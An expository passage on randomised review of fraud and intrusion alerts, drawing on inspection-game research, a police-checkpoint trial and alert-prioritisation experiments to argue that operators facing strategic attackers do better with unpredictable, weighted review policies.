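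A fixed order of review is predictable in the same way. Suppose reviewers have time for only one of two types of flag. Attack A raises the first type and does 1 unit of damage to the operator if it succeeds. Attack B raises the second type and does 3 units. The attacker knows the review policy and chooses the attack that does more damage under that policy.

| Reviewers' policy | Average loss from attack A | Average loss from attack B | Loss the attacker can cause |
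|---|---|---|---|
| Always open B's flags | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always open A's flags | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Open B's flags 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Always reviewing the more dangerous type is better than tossing a coin, but a weighted random choice is better than both. The weighting makes the two attacks equally damaging, much as a minimax threshold makes the operator's loss the same at every attack rate.

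Unpredictable police checks worked much better than predictable ones in a field trial in Rajasthan, India. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues compared drunk-driving checkpoints that stayed at the best location with checkpoints that rotated among three locations. The sample covered 183 police stations in 11 districts, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect.

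Drivers had learned where the police were and responded. Banerjee (2017), the trial's registry entry under the same title, estimates that the best policy would put half the checks on roads that initially had less drunk driving. A fraud team that opens only its highest-scoring flags is like a police force that keeps every checkpoint on the worst road.

Violators can also exploit predictable inspection times. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) models a factory manager who can start polluting at any time in a fixed period, and an inspector who can make one unannounced check before a complete check at the end. The inspector does best by choosing a random time, though never very late in the period, when there is little damage left to prevent. If the unannounced check is always accurate, the manager still pollutes undetected for about 37% of the period on average.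 If it misses 10% of violations and raises false alarms 10% of the time, the average is about 41%.

After a false alarm in this model, the manager knows that the inspector has used up the only check and starts polluting at once. Attackers who can see that a review team is busy have a similar advantage. An operator should therefore avoid revealing how long its review queue is, for instance through the time it takes to answer appeals.

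### Randomised alert prioritisation

A real review team handles many types of flag, and the best odds of reviewing each type depend on what is already in the queue. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to calculate those odds.

Their attacker sees the alerts waiting for review, remembers which ones the defender investigated before, and knows the probabilities in the defender's policy, but doesn't know which alerts the defender will draw this time. The defender sees only the number of alerts of each type.

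Each attack has a cost, and the attacker has a limited budget per period. An attack succeeds unless the defender investigates at least one of the alerts it raises. Getting caught brings no further penalty, so the model suits attackers with disposable accounts.

Each side has far too many possible policies to compare them all, so the program starts with a few simple ones for each and finds the equilibrium among them. It then trains neural networks to find each side's best reply to the other's current mix, adds these replies to the list, and solves the game again. It stops at an approximate equilibrium, when neither side can find a noticeably better reply. This took fewer than 15 rounds in the experiments.

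The intrusion experiment used recorded network traffic and Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector. The recordings came from only ten ordinary desktops, so Tong and colleagues multiplied the false alerts by 100 to imitate a larger network. This gave about 91,800 false alerts of seven types every half hour. In the main comparison, the defender could investigate up to 1,000 alerts in each half hour, about 1% of the total.

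The attacks differed greatly in how many alerts they raised. A brute-force attack, which tries many passwords, raised 1,230 alerts among about 7,200 false ones of the same type. Checking ten of these alerts at random would catch the attack 79% of the time. A web attack raised six alerts among about 1,600 false ones, and checking 100 at random would catch it only 32% of the time. A good policy can therefore use very few checks on attacks that raise many alerts and keep most of its checks for attacks that raise few.

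Measured by the defender's expected loss, the randomised policy did 50% better than dividing checks equally among alert types. Equal division did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities. An attacker who knew those priorities could choose attacks whose alerts the defender rarely opened.

The fraud experiment used 284,807 card transactions, fewer than 0.2% of them fraudulent. Tong and colleagues trained a detector and grouped the frauds into types. They left out any type of alert that only frauds raised, because a defender should always investigate those. Three types of alert remained, with an average of 96 false alerts per half hour, and the defender could investigate 10 to 30. The randomised policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives. These included two earlier game-theoretic methods, GAIN and RIO, which sometimes did worse than dividing the checks equally.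 Tong and colleagues attribute this to both methods planning for only one period at a time.

A defender rarely knows an attacker's budget. In the intrusion experiment, the defender assumed a budget of 120 while the true budget ranged from 60 to 180, and the defender's result was only about 5% worse than with full knowledge of the budget. In the fraud experiment, the defender assumed a budget of 2 when the true one could be 1 or 3, and the result was less than 10% worse. When the defender slightly underestimated the budget in that experiment, the result was at most 3% worse.

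These results are good evidence that a fixed order is a mistake against an attacker who knows it, but weaker evidence about how much a real operator would gain by abandoning it. The attacks came from a short list known to both sides, the defender knew how many false alerts to expect, and the attacker couldn't send harmless decoys. The misjudged budgets were wrong by at most a factor of two, and an attacker with cheap accounts may exceed the operator's estimate by much more.

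### Do attackers know the policy?

Most attackers have never seen the operator's review policy, and few calculate a best reply to it. Tong and colleagues argue that it is still safe to assume an attacker who has done both, because their game is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains what the other loses. A less informed attacker can do no better against the same policy.

This caution makes the new policy perform worse against naive attackers. When the simulated fraudster chose the attacks with the largest payoff, RIO beat the new policy by 8% with a small review budget and by 13% with a large one. But with the large budget, a fraudster who planned more carefully could make RIO's result nearly 18% worse. An operator that chooses RIO because it believes its attackers are naive could therefore do worse if they start to plan.

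Cheap accounts also make it easy for attackers to learn the operator's inspection policy. If the operator inspects 20% of sessions and closes an account as soon as it finds an attack, an attacker can send one attack from each of 1,000 accounts and count the closures. The operator will close about 200 accounts, give or take 25, so for $150 the attacker can estimate the inspection rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Closing accounts in batches would slow this down, but it would also leave attackers active for longer.

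Not knowing the policy is a bigger problem for deterrence, which works only on people who know they are likely to get caught. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) ran an online experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points intended for a charity. This person knew the penalty but not the chance of detection, which another member had set between 25% and 85%.

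When someone had chosen the penalty deliberately, the enforcers set higher detection rates along with higher penalties. The potential takers didn't expect this, and their average estimate of the detection rate was the same at every penalty. An operator that increases both its penalties and its inspections therefore can't rely on attackers to infer the second from the first. It has to publish the inspection rate or let attackers experience it. (The enforcers' behaviour is the opposite of Tsebelis's prediction, but they were protecting a charity's money and may have had different motives from an operator.)

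Publishing the review rate helps only if the rate is high enough to deter attacks. The operator in the running example would gain nothing by announcing how few sessions its reviewers open. In a zero-sum game like the one in Tong's experiments, announcing the review policy can't improve the operator's result against an attacker who already knows it, and would help an attacker who doesn't. An operator in this position does better to keep its odds of review secret, but to choose odds that would still work if they leaked.

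Chiarini and Marzano also question whether anyone really randomises. In equilibrium, attacking and not attacking have the same expected payoff, so an attacker has no reason to mix them in exactly the right proportions. But a group of attackers can produce a stable attack rate without any of them randomising. Each needs slightly different resources to attack or fears a slightly different penalty, so some always attack and others never do. The result looks random to the operator, who can't see these differences.

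The operator, by contrast, should randomise deliberately. People who try to choose flags at random may fall into habits that an attacker can learn, so a computer should make the draw. Tong and colleagues suggest drawing after all the alerts for the period have arrived, when the attacker can no longer respond.
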